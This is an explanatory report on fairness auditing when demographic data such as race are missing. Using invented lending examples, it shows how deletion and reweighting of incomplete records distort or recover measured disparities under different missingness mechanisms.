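# Fairness analysis when sensitive attributes are missing

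## Fairness measures, missing data and why group records are incomplete

Fairness analysis compares how a decision system treats different groups of people. For instance, a mortgage lender might want to know whether it approves white and Black applicants at the same rate. The calculation is simple, since the lender only has to divide approvals by applications within each group and compare the results. But it needs to know each applicant's race, and for many applicants it has no record of this.

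In American home lending, enough demographic data is missing to make national trends hard to read. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires lenders to report on the applications they receive, including applicants' demographic data. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition (NCRC) found in the 2021 data that the share of home purchase loans going to Black and Hispanic borrowers had risen slightly since 2020. But the share of loans with no demographic data had also risen, so NCRC could not tell whether the gain was real.

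### An invented lender

Take an imaginary lender that received 2,000 applications last year, half from white applicants and half from Black applicants. These are the true figures, including who would have repaid, which no real lender could know in full:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 480 | 360 |
| Would repay, refused | 120 | 140 |
| Would default, approved | 120 | 90 |
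| Would default, refused | 280 | 410 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The lender sees less than this. Its application form has a box for race, and half of the applicants leave it blank. Staff ask again at closing, when approved borrowers come in to sign, and most of those borrowers answer. So the lender ends up knowing the race of 90% of the people it approved and 50% of the people it refused, which is 1,420 applicants in total.

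A is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic by which an analyst compares groups, which here is race. X is the other features in the application, such as income and credit history. Y is the true outcome, which is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. Ŷ is the system's prediction or decision, here 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. R is the observation indicator, which is 1 when a row is complete and 0 when something in it is missing. Leaving repayment aside for now, this lender's only gaps are in race, so R = 0 means the race box is blank.

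Papers define R differently. Like Zhang and Long (2021) in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, this report uses R = 1 for a complete row. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, use R = 1 for a missing value.

### Four fairness criteria

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions. For any two groups a and b:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

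The vertical bar means "among", so the left side is the probability of approval among members of group a. In lending, the condition is that white and Black applicants must get loans at the same rate. The invented lender fails it because it approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a gap of 15 percentage points.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, thought this criterion seriously flawed. A lender could satisfy it by approving creditworthy people in one group and picking at random in the other, so long as the percentages matched. And if repayment rates really differ between groups, even a lender with perfect foresight would violate it. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like by fixing the true outcome first:

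P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

In lending, equalized odds requires that race make no difference to the chance of approval, both among people who would repay and among people who would default. The approval rate in the first group is the true-positive rate (TPR), and the approval rate in the second is the false-positive rate (FPR). The lender meets neither requirement, because its TPR is 80% for white applicants and 72% for Black applicants, and its FPR is 30% for white applicants and 18% for Black applicants.

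Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the first half:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

People who would pay the loan back have the same chance of getting it, whatever their race. The lender misses this by 8 points.

Predictive parity turns the conditioning round and starts from the decision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

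One fairness measure requires that the same share of approved borrowers repay in each group. The lender passes this test because 480 of its 600 approved white applicants and 360 of its 450 approved Black applicants would repay, which is 80% in each group.

A lender can pass one test and fail the other three because of a piece of algebra. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked it out for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Carried over to lending, let p be the share of a group that would repay and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of its approved borrowers who would. Then, within each group:

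FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false-positive rate is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.30 for white applicants and 1 × 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.18 for Black applicants. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates p, their true-positive and false-positive rates cannot both match, except in trivial cases such as perfect prediction. In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates.

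An audit with more than two groups usually reports the gap between the highest and lowest groups, as Tomar (2025) does in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* For equalized odds, Tomar uses the larger of the true-positive and false-positive gaps, which is 12 points for the invented lender.

All four criteria sort people by A before doing anything else. An applicant with a blank race box therefore counts towards none of them.

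### Three missingness mechanisms

The harm from missing values depends on the process that produced them, which statisticians call the missingness mechanism. Since a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, they have divided these mechanisms into three types.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the probability that a value is missing does not depend on any of the variables: P(R = 1 | A, X, Y, Ŷ) = P(R = 1). For example, suppose a computer fault erases the race field from one in ten applications at random. The applications that still list race are then a random sample of all applications.

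Data are missing at random (MAR) if the chance that a value is missing depends only on what the analyst can observe. When race is the only incomplete column, this means P(R = 1 | A, X, Y, Ŷ) = P(R = 1 | X, Y, Ŷ). Among people with the same values in the other columns, the chance that race is missing does not depend on race. For example, Fortune (2024) reported that under HMDA, in-person and phone applicants have to provide demographic data but online applicants can opt out. If online applicants of every race opt out at the same rate, and the lender records who applied online, the gaps are MAR. The imaginary lender's gaps are also MAR, because they depend on the lender's decisions, which it knows. The name is misleading because the gaps are random only after the analyst accounts for the observed columns, and Mohan and Pearl list several statisticians who have complained about it.

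Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for the observed data. Suppose some Black applicants expect the lender to hold their race against them, and so leave the race box blank more often than white applicants with the same income, application route and decision. An applicant who left the box blank is then more likely to be Black than one who filled it in, even if the two match on everything else in the file.

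Whether group data are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR) depends partly on what else the lender keeps. If online applicants leave their group blank more often, and one group applies online more than the other, blanks will be more common in that group. Deleting the record of who applied online changes the missing data from MAR to MNAR, even though the applicants' behavior is the same, because the file no longer contains the reason for the difference.

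### Why nobody can confirm MAR from the data

MCAR is the easiest assumption to reject. The lender is missing race for 105 of its 1,050 approved applicants (10%) and 475 of its 950 refused applicants (50%), and deleting values at random would not produce that gap. In *Fairness and Missing Values*, Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019) ran a standard test for MCAR on three datasets with fairness problems, covering incomes, criminal reoffending and Titanic passengers, and rejected it for all three.

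MAR is another matter. Here is everything the lender knows about race and decisions:

| | Recorded as white | Recorded as Black | Race missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 540 | 405 | 105 |
| Refused | 200 | 275 | 475 |

The 475 refused applicants with no recorded race are actually 200 white people and 275 Black people, the same mix as among the refused applicants who answered. Suppose instead that they were 300 white people and 175 Black people. The lender would then have approved 600 of 1,100 white applicants (54.5%) and 450 of 900 Black applicants (50%), a gap of 4.5 points instead of the true 15. Refused white applicants would have left the box blank far more often than refused Black applicants, which is MNAR, but the lender's table would be the same. More applications wouldn't help the lender tell the two cases apart, since a million rows in the same proportions would fit both equally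 well.

Mohan and Pearl call a quantity recoverable if enough incomplete data would determine it, given stated assumptions about how values came to be missing. The approval gap is recoverable if the lender can assume that the data are missing at random (MAR). The lender has to base that assumption on knowledge of how the blanks arose.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues state that nobody can test MAR, because doing so would require the missing data. Mohan and Pearl prove that this is true when only one column has gaps, but that the data can sometimes refute MAR when two or more do. For example, if income is also missing for some applicants, MAR implies that, among refused applicants whose race is on file, Black and white applicants are equally likely to have left income blank. If the rates differ, MAR is false. Equal rates tell the lender only that this check didn't find a problem.

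Part of the disagreement is about definitions. According to *Diagnosing and Handling Common Violations of Missing at Random*, the test applies to a somewhat stronger version of MAR than Rubin's original, but it is hard to imagine realistic cases where the original holds and the stronger version fails. In practice, then, failing the test is evidence against the original version too, but passing it does little to establish that the data are MAR. In *Missing data in ecology*, Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues (2025) describe assumptions about the missingness mechanism as generally hard, if not impossible, to evaluate directly.

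### What exactly is missing

"Missing data" means several different things in fairness papers, and results for one meaning do not apply to another. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) complained in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* that the field had no common terms for these meanings.

The sensitive attribute may be missing, as with the lender's blank race boxes. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) divides this case further, into data that records group membership for some people and data that records it for nobody. It also matters whether the attribute is missing for the model builder, the auditor or both. Tomar hides race and sex only from the steps that train and adjust a model, and keeps the full record for measuring the result. Such experiments test ways of building models with incomplete data, but they can't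 show how inaccurate an audit becomes when the auditor's group labels are incomplete too.

An ordinary feature may be missing while race is complete. *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2026) studies this case and explicitly assumes that the sensitive attribute has no gaps. Such cases are common in practice. In the Adult dataset, a set of US census records often used in fairness research, about 6% of rows lack an occupation. Bhatti and colleagues make gaps more frequent in disadvantaged groups, and the resulting data are missing at random (MAR) because group membership is observed. The same pattern of non-response would be missing not at random (MNAR) if race were the missing column.

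The outcome, Y, may be missing. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records of refused applicants include race, income and the decision but not Y. Approval rates are still easy to calculate, but true-positive rates are not, because the people who would have repaid include 260 applicants the lender turned away.

The whole row may also be missing because of an earlier decision. The widely used German credit dataset contains only people whose loans a bank had approved, as Goel and colleagues point out. Police records of weapons searches also omit anyone the police did not search. A lender that tests a new scoring model on data about approved applicants measures how the model treats people the old system approved, but the model will be used to score everyone who applies.

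### Why group records have gaps

The most obvious cause is refusal. Many people decline to give their race, some because they expect the answer to count against them. Wang and colleagues give the example of job applicants who withhold their gender in fields dominated by the other one. *Minoritised Ethnic People's Security and Privacy Concerns and Responses* (2025) describes the difficulties that people from ethnic minorities have when online services ask about ethnicity, and warns that the resulting patchy data could impede work against discrimination. In *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), He, Baranowska and colleagues expect low trust among job applicants to leave samples sparse and biased. Fear of discrimination is statistically the worst cause because it suggests that the data are missing not at random (MNAR), and because it removes from the record the people an audit is meant to protect.

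A recorded refusal is not always a real one. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, found that in 2022 over 7,000 loan officers marked demographic information as "not provided by the applicant" on at least 95% of their mortgage applications. It called such rates implausible and suspected that some officers discourage applicants from answering or report refusals that never happened. Lenders it classed as outliers accounted for 79% of all records without demographic information from 2018 to 2022. A good part of applicants' apparent reluctance may therefore be due to the conduct of particular offices, which changes the likely missing-data mechanism. A lender that knows which officer handled each file can at least include the officer in its analysis.

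Group records are sometimes incomplete because nobody asked people for the information. Fortune reported that companies that buy loans from the original lender do not have to track borrowers' demographics. In other cases the law limits what can be asked, as EU data protection rules do for ethnicity. Answers can also be lost through data-entry mistakes, equipment failures and corrupted files, all of which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list. These losses come closest to being missing completely at random (MCAR), unless the faulty system served only one branch or neighbourhood.

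### What analysts do about the gaps

One option is to treat people whose group is not recorded as a separate category. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, analysed over 37 million US mortgage applications and included "race not provided" as a category alongside Black and Hispanic applicants. This avoids guessing applicants' race, but the people in that category could be of any race.

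Imputation fills each missing value with an estimate. The estimate can be as crude as the most common answer in the column, or it can come from a model that predicts the missing value from the other columns.

A proxy is observed information, or a prediction made from it, that stands in for the missing sensitive attribute, such as a guess at race from surname and address. Wang and colleagues caution that the analysis can understate or overstate bias if the proxy is only weakly linked to the real attribute.

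Listwise deletion, also called complete-case analysis, drops every row that has a missing value. It is the default in many statistical packages, and some well-known fairness toolkits did it automatically when Martínez-Plumed and colleagues checked in 2019. NCRC adopted it in 2024 for its calculations of lending by race. According to Fortune, analysts had long assumed that borrowers who gave no race were mostly white, but NCRC argued that they were more diverse and should be left out. For the invented lender, deletion would leave 1,420 of the 2,000 applications and raise the approval rate in the data from just over half to two thirds.

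## What deleting incomplete rows does to a measured disparity, and when reweighting repairs it

If the invented lender deletes every application with no recorded race, it keeps 740 white applicants, of whom it approved 540, and 680 Black applicants, of whom it approved 405. The measured approval rates are then 73.0% and 59.6%, while the true rates are 60% and 45%. Both measured rates are far too high, but by similar amounts, so the gap between them is 13.4 points instead of 15.

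The lender would have measured the disparity more accurately by using only the race data from the application form. Half of all applicants gave their race there. If that share was the same for every combination of race and loan decision, the form data would have shown 300 approvals among 500 white applicants and 225 among 500 Black applicants, matching the true approval rates of 60% and 45%. Asking again at closing distorted the measured rates because all 420 additional answers came from approved applicants.

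### How deletion changes an approval rate

After deletion, the lender is measuring the approval rate among people with R = 1. By the definition of conditional probability, that rate is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, R = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1, R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = a)

The top of the fraction is the share of group a who both got approval and gave their race. That share equals the group's approval rate times the response rate among its approved members, which gives

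P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, R = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) × P(R = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = a)

A group's measured approval rate is its true rate times a distortion factor, which is the response rate among the group's approved applicants divided by the response rate in the whole group. The factor is 0.90/0.74, or about 1.22, for white applicants and 0.90/0.68, or about 1.32, for Black applicants. It is larger for Black applicants because the lender refused a larger share of them, and refused applicants more often have blanks.

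The factor equals 1 when approved and refused members of a group answer at the same rate. If that holds in every group, deletion leaves all the approval rates correct apart from sampling noise, even if the groups differ widely in how often they answer. If it fails in any group, the measured gap is correct only by coincidence.

This condition does not line up with the usual three mechanisms of missingness. When race is the missing column and disclosure depends on race alone, the data are missing not at random (MNAR), usually considered the worst case, but deletion does not bias each group's approval rate. When disclosure depends on the decision alone, the data are missing at random (MAR), and deletion distorts every rate. He and colleagues, who study voluntary donation of personal data for audits of hiring software, think data missing completely at random (MCAR) are nearly impossible there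 and give the example of a minority group whose members are less likely to donate. That pattern alone does not bias a measure of demographic parity, but the audit goes wrong if the minority members who withhold their data are mainly those who were rejected.

### Three patterns of disclosure

A second imaginary lender, with rounder figures, shows how much the pattern matters. Groups a and b have 1,000 applicants each. The lender approves 600 from group a and 400 from group b, so the true gap is 20 points. Here are three ways its applicants might answer the question about group membership:

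| | Who answers | Group a on record | Group b on record | Gap after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case (i) | 80% of a and 40% of b, whatever the decision | 480 approved, 320 refused | 160 approved, 240 refused | 20.0 points |
| Case (ii) | 40% of b's refused applicants, 80% of everyone else | 480 approved, 320 refused | 320 approved, 240 refused | 2.9 points |
| Case (iii) | 80% of approved and 40% of refused applicants, in both groups | 480 approved, 160 refused | 320 approved, 240 refused | 17.9 points |

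In case (i), the lender still gets both rates right, at 60% and 40%, after losing 60% of group b, but its estimate of the gap is less precise. If the applicants are a sample from a larger pool of possible applicants, a full file would give a gap of 20 points with a 95% margin of error of about ±4.3 points. With 800 answers from a and 400 from b, the margin is about ±5.9 points, and group b contributes twice as much of the variance as group a.

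Case (ii) is the one to worry about. Group a's approval rate is still 60%, but group b's is now 320 out of 560, or 57.1%, because deletion removed so many of its refused applicants. Almost all of the disparity has disappeared. If 30% of b's refused applicants had answered instead of 40%, group b would appear to have the higher approval rate, 64% against 60%, and an auditor might start looking for discrimination against group a.

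Case (iii) has the same pattern as the first lender's. Deletion raises group a's rate to 75% and group b's to 57.1%, narrowing the gap by 2.1 points. But deletion can also widen a disparity when refused applicants answer less often. If a lender approved 20% of one group and 10% of the other, with the same response rates of 80% for approved applicants and 40% for refused ones, deletion would raise the measured approval rates to 33.3% and 18.2%, and the gap from 10 points to 15.2.

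In the third pattern, response depends only on the decision, so two groups with equal approval rates still have equal rates after deletion, and the group with the higher true rate still has the higher measured rate. The lender can therefore trust the direction of the measured disparity, but not its size. In case (ii), the lender can't trust the direction either.

### Why the odds ratio survives

The odds ratio is more robust to deletion than the gap is. The odds of approval are the number of approvals per refusal, which is 1.5 for group a (600 to 400) and 0.67 for group b (400 to 600). Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. After deletion, it is still 2.25 in cases (i) and (iii) but falls to 1.125 in case (ii).

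Deletion multiplies each group's odds of approval by the response rate of its approved members divided by the response rate of its refused members. If both groups have the same multiplier, it cancels when the lender divides one group's odds by the other's. The multiplier is 2 for both groups in case (iii), but in case (ii) it is 1 for group a and 2 for group b.

Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter (2015), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, set out the general rule for epidemiologists, who want to know how an exposure relates to a disease. With group membership as the exposure and the decision as the outcome, deletion leaves the odds ratio unbiased in large samples if

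P(R = 1 | A, Ŷ) = s(A) × t(Ŷ)

for some functions s and t. This covers response that depends on the group alone, response that depends on the decision alone, and cases where the two effects simply multiply. Suppose members of one group often skip the race question and, separately, the lender loses some of its refused files. The data are then MNAR, but the odds ratio is safe.

A linear regression of decisions on group membership estimates the gap in percentage points, while a logistic regression estimates the logarithm of the odds ratio. According to a table in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, deleting incomplete rows when missingness depends on the outcome biases the linear estimate, unless the true association is zero, but does not bias the logistic estimate.

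The odds ratio is a poor substitute for the gap, however. An odds ratio of 2.25 fits approval rates of 60% and 40%, but also 10% and 4.7%. Deletion can also bias the odds ratio when the yes-or-no decision comes from applying a threshold to a score, as it does in much of lending. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* shows that this happens if the chance of being on record depends on the underlying score. For example, applicants who narrowly missed a lender's cutoff may answer more readily than those who missed it by a lot. If one group's refused applicants have lower scores on average, they will then answer less often than the other group's, which is a version of case (ii). In the paper's calculations, with a true odds ratio of 1.5, the bias was very small when the link between score and response was weak, even with a great deal of missing data, and it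 grew as the link strengthened.

### Can the lender tell which case it is in?

Bartlett and colleagues suggest fitting a regression that predicts whether a record is complete from the columns with no gaps. They tried this on data from 16,327 British flight crew, used to study whether flying hours predicted death over the next 15 years. Body mass index was missing for 643 people. Missingness was associated with age, sex, route type and flying hours, but showed no association with death once the regression included those variables, so they judged that deleting the incomplete records was probably safe.

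The lender can do the same, but it will learn less because the gaps are in the group column, which it needs to measure the disparity. In case (iii), it would find that 80% of approved applicants and 40% of refused applicants gave their group. In case (ii), the figures would be 80% and 56%. In both cases, response is associated with the decision. Under Bartlett and colleagues' guidance for a missing exposure, an analyst who finds an association with the outcome alone would infer that response depends only on the outcome, which leaves the odds ratio unbiased. That inference is right in case (iii) and wrong in case (ii). Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that their guidance is not definitive, since associations can cancel and make a harmful mechanism look harmless.

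### Weighting the rows that remain

Inverse-probability weighting still deletes incomplete rows, but compensates by weighting each complete case by the inverse of its estimated probability of being complete (Little, Carpenter and Lee, 2024, *A Comparison of Three Popular Methods for Handling Missing Data*). If four in five people with given characteristics answer, each respondent counts as 1.25 people, and if two in five answer, each counts as 2.5.

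In case (iii), where response depends only on the decision, the lender can calculate the response probabilities from its own records because it knows every applicant's decision. It has group membership for 800 of 1,000 approved applicants and 400 of 1,000 refused ones, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, and the weights are their inverses, 1.25 and 2.5. After weighting, group a has 480 × 1.25 = 600 approvals and 160 × 2.5 = 400 refusals, and group b has 320 × 1.25 = 400 approvals and 240 × 2.5 = 600 refusals. The approval rates are again 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points.

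The general argument is short. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, give it for weights of the form P(R = 1)/P(R = 1 | X, A, Y), with R standing in for their selection variable. For the lender, whose response rates depend on group and decision, the share of complete rows that are approved members of group a is

P(Ŷ = 1, A = a) × P(R = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) / P(R = 1)

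Multiplying the share among complete rows, P(Ŷ = 1, A = a | R = 1), by P(R = 1)/P(R = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) gives P(Ŷ = 1, A = a), the share in the full population. The same holds for refused applicants, so every approval rate is correct. P(R = 1) is the same for everyone and cancels when the lender computes a rate, so the lender can use the weights 1.25 and 2.5 without it.

Each weight should be the inverse of the probability of response, given everything that affects response. In case (ii) that includes the group, which the lender is missing, so the best it can do is weight by the decision alone. It has group membership for 800 of 1,000 approved applicants and 560 of 1,000 refused ones, so the weights are 1.25 and about 1.79. Group a's approval rate becomes 51.2% and group b's becomes 48.3%. The weighted file now has the right overall approval rate of 50%, which deletion had got wrong, but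 the gap is still about 2.9 points. The right weight for a refused member of group b is 2.5, but the lender could calculate that only if it knew how many such people there were. It can still bound the gap but cannot estimate it without further assumptions.

Reweighting may still work if the weights use other columns. Suppose b's refused applicants withhold their group because most of them applied online, and online applicants who received the same decision are equally likely to withhold it whichever group they belong to. Weights built from the decision and the application route would then recover the 20-point disparity.

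Weighting can also bias approval rates that deletion leaves correct. In case (i), response depends only on the group, but because group b has more refusals, the lender finds response rates of 64% among approved applicants and 56% among refused ones. A careful analyst would correct for that difference. The correction gives approval rates of 56.8% and 36.8%, each more than 3 points too low, whereas deletion gave exactly 60% and 40%. The gap barely changes, but only because the two errors happen to be similar.

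Agreement between two treatments of missing data is therefore weak evidence that either is right. In case (ii), deletion and weighting both give a disparity of 2.9 points, but the true disparity is 20. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) reports a company's audit of its own software for deciding whether health insurance will cover a treatment. The audit first keeps people with unknown characteristics as a separate category and then drops them. The conclusions for sex, age and socioeconomic status stay the same, which is useful to know but does not show that they are correct.

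Weighting is attractive in practice because it needs only one model, of who has complete data. Imputation needs a model of the missing values themselves, as Seaman, White and colleagues (2012) point out in *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting*. They consider imputation generally more efficient, and warn that a poor model can cause important bias under either method when a lot of data are missing. Weighting also fails for any group whose members never answer, because nobody in that group has complete data to weight.

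### Zhang and Long's bounds on the error

Zhang and Long gave the first theoretical answer to how far off a weighted estimate of a fairness measure can be. They distinguish the complete data domain, the population with nothing missing, from the complete case domain, the population of people whose rows have no missing values. An analyst wants to know about fairness in the complete data domain but can measure it only in the complete case domain. In their setting, the sensitive attribute is always recorded, and the missing values are in other features or in the outcome.

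Their measure is the accuracy parity gap. For a model g, let E₀ and E₁ be its average error in groups 0 and 1, where the error for one person is |g(x) − y|, the distance between the prediction and the truth. The gap is

Δ(g) = |E₀(g) − E₁(g)|

For yes-or-no decisions, the accuracy parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of wrong decisions. The first lender wrongly refused 120 white applicants and wrongly approved 120, so it was wrong about 24% of them. It was wrong about 230 Black applicants, or 23%. Its accuracy parity gap is only 1 point, despite the 15-point gap in approvals. The measure counts refusing a good borrower and approving a bad one as the same mistake. Zhang and Long say their framework can be adapted to other measures, including equal opportunity.

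The deletion identity carries over if "wrong decision" takes the place of "approval": deletion does no harm when people the model gets wrong are as likely to have complete rows as other members of their group. Where that fails, the estimator uses weights. For each group it takes the complete cases, multiplies each person's error by a weight ω, and averages:

Êₐ(g, ω) = (1/nₐ) × Σ ω(zᵢ, Aᵢ) × |g(xᵢ) − yᵢ|

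Here nₐ is the number of complete cases in group a, z is a person's features and outcome together, and the weights average 1 within each group. The estimated gap is the absolute difference between the two averages.

Theorem 1 is an upper bound. With high probability, the estimated gap differs from the true one by no more than the sum, over both groups, of two terms:

d_TV(Tₐ, ωSₐ) + √( B × Cₐ / (nₐ × [(1 + Dₐ/B) × log(1 + B/Dₐ) − 1]) )

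In the first term, Tₐ is the distribution of group a in the full population, and ωSₐ is the distribution of its complete cases after weighting. The total variation distance, d_TV, is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any one event. This term accounts for error from wrong weights. It does not shrink as the data grow, and it is zero if the weights are exactly right.

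For approvals at the second lender in case (ii), with no weights, the same kind of distance is zero for group a and 17.1 points for group b, and the measured gap is off by exactly 17.1 points. In case (iii), the distance is 15.0 points for group a and 17.1 for group b, a total of 32.1, but the measured gap is off by only 2.1 points because both approval rates are wrong in the same direction. A bound of this kind adds the errors and ignores cancellation, so it can greatly overstate the error in the gap.

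The second term is sampling error. B is the largest weight, Dₐ is the average squared weight, and Cₐ grows with the flexibility of g's model family and, slowly, with the sample size. Uneven weights make this term larger. In case (iii), Dₐ is 1.12 in both groups, so group b's 560 answers give roughly the same precision as 500 equally weighted ones.

Most of this error comes from the smaller group, because its rate is estimated from fewer people. Suppose there are 2,000 complete cases and errors are equally variable in both groups. Splitting them 100 to 1,900 instead of evenly makes the standard error of the gap about 2.3 times as large. Adding another 1,900 people from the large group would then reduce it by only about 1%. Zhang and Long's upper bound shrinks at the rate √(log n₀/n₀), where n₀ is the number of complete cases in the smaller group. Even a disclosure pattern like case (i), which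 leaves the rates unbiased, can therefore make an audit's estimate too noisy to be useful if the group that doesn't disclose was already small.

Theorem 2 is a lower bound, and it applies when the weights are the true ones. The signed difference between the groups' errors is then off by at least

(1/24) × √(σ₀²/n₀ + σ₁²/n₁)

where σₐ² is the variance of the weighted errors in group a. So even perfect knowledge of why data are missing leaves an error that shrinks only with the square root of the sample. The theorem's guarantee is peculiar, though: the bound holds with a probability of at least 7/1440, or about half a percent. In Zhang and Long's simulations it did much better, lying close to the fifth percentile of the actual errors.

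The upper bound was less useful in practice. For a classifier tested on simulated data with 50,000 people in each group, the bound limited the true gap to between 0 and 0.25, and the actual gap was about 0.13. That range rules out an extremely unfair model but not a perfectly fair one, and few real audits have 100,000 people.

### When weights make things worse

Nothing in the first term of the bound stops a bad set of weights from moving the complete cases further away from the population than they were before. Zhang and Long tested how often this happens by deleting values from data they knew in full. One dataset held records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending. They trained a model to predict reoffending within two years, compared its accuracy for men and women, and removed values from one feature and from the outcome.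 This is how far the estimated gap was from the true one, in percentage points, on average over 100 runs:

| Source of the weights | MCAR | MAR | MNAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.16 | 1.52 | 5.32 |
| True probabilities | 1.14 | 1.14 | 3.83 |
| Logistic regression | 1.17 | 1.24 | 5.11 |
| Random forest | 1.16 | 1.46 | 5.32 |
| Support vector machine | 1.37 | 46.5 | 9.64 |
| XGBoost | 1.19 | 1.37 | 5.05 |

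Under MCAR, there is no bias for weighting to correct. Under MAR, weights estimated by logistic regression gave most of the benefit of the true weights, but Zhang and Long had favored that method by using a logistic formula to decide which values to delete. Weights from the support vector machine raised the error from 1.5 points to 46.5. Under MNAR, none of the estimated weights helped much. Even the true weights left an error of 3.8 points, probably because some kinds of people hardly ever had complete rows, so the few who did received large weights.

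Although random forests and XGBoost are more flexible than logistic regression, they did not beat it here or in the simulations. Zhang and Long's explanation is that these methods train on labels that record only whether a row is complete, and a flexible model can predict those labels well without estimating the probability well. If a person had a 60% chance of a complete row and happened to have one, a model that returns 99% has classified the row correctly but produced a bad weight.

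The other dataset came from an Alzheimer's research project with gene activity and clinical data on 649 patients, and the model predicted the size of part of the brain. Under MAR, even the true weights barely reduced the average error, from 0.0038 to 0.0037. Weights estimated by logistic regression, again the correct form of model, raised it to 0.0046, and those from a random forest nearly doubled it, to 0.0074. The spread between runs was about as large as the averages, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, with 500 patients for training and 1,000 features, estimated weights did not reduce the average error even when they came from the correct form of model.

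The experiments also supported the point about small groups. With the total number of defendants fixed at 800, the error grew as the ratio of men to women rose from 1 to 9. The Alzheimer's data showed the same pattern with 150 patients.

Weighting had an easier task in these tests than it would for the lender, because gender was always recorded and could be used to compute the weights. Results were more encouraging for a reweighting method by Wang and Singh that handles missing values in categorical features. According to Bhatti and colleagues, it reduced the harm to fairness under both MAR and MNAR, with a small loss of accuracy.

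### Selection bias in the outcome data

The identity also applies to people whom an earlier decision kept out of the data, such as refused applicants in a file of repayments, because the calculation is the same whether a row was deleted or never recorded. If R = 1 means "approved", then within each group the share of good borrowers among those on record is the true share times the approval rate of good borrowers, divided by the approval rate of all applicants. For the first lender, this is 0.60 × 0.80/0.60 = 80% for white applicants and 0.50 × 0.72/0.45 = 80% for Black applicants. The two groups therefore look equally creditworthy among people with known outcomes, although 60% of all white applicants and 50% of all Black applicants would repay.

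*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a system trained to reduce the disparity among accepted people can learn to do so by choosing whom to accept, without reducing the disparity in the population as a whole.

Outside auditors have a related problem when a company will not share its customer data and they must test its model on people from elsewhere. Garcia Bourrée (2025), in *P2NIA*, proves that the error in measured demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds can grow in proportion to the total variation distance between the auditor's sample and the real population. In the paper's example, an auditor uses data from another state to check for sex disparities in a model trained on Californians to predict whether someone earns over $50,000.

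A representative sample can help a great deal even if it lacks outcomes. In *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues (2025) combine such a sample with a biased one that has outcomes. To estimate a group's true-positive rate, they weight each person with a positive outcome by how common that person's features are among the group's positives in the population, relative to the group's positives in the biased data. They estimate the weights by assuming that both datasets contain the same clusters of people in different proportions. On simulated data with strong selection bias, the uncorrected fairness measures were off by as much as 0.25 to 0.4, while the corrected ones were only slightly less accurate than under mild bias. The test was easy for the method, because the simulated clusters had exactly the assumed shape and the method was given the number of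 clusters.

One version of the method works even when the data with outcomes lacks group membership, as long as the representative sample includes it. This version did slightly better than the one that used group labels throughout, because it could use everyone's outcomes instead of relying on a handful from the smaller group. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues used it to audit MutPred2, a program that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. The database of variants with known effects often omits the patient's ancestry for privacy reasons, so the ordinary calculation was impossible. They compared Europeans with four other ancestry groups and found no difference above 0.021 on any of three fairness measures, but the true figures aren't available to check this result against.

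Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, deal with models that move to a new population after training on data with selectively recorded outcomes, such as a hospital model whose developers know the result of a test only for patients whose doctors ordered it. Their estimator is doubly robust, meaning that it combines weights with predictions so that each can make up for errors in the other. Without the adjustment for the new population, it averages this quantity over everyone:

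μ(X) + (R/π(X)) × (L − μ(X))

L is the model's error on a person, μ(X) is a prediction of that error from the person's features, and π(X) is the probability that the person's outcome is recorded. Everyone contributes their predicted error to the estimate, and people with recorded outcomes also contribute a weighted correction for how wrong the prediction was. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in μ and π, so the estimate can be very good even when both are only moderately accurate. This improves on plain weighting, where any error in π directly affects the estimate.

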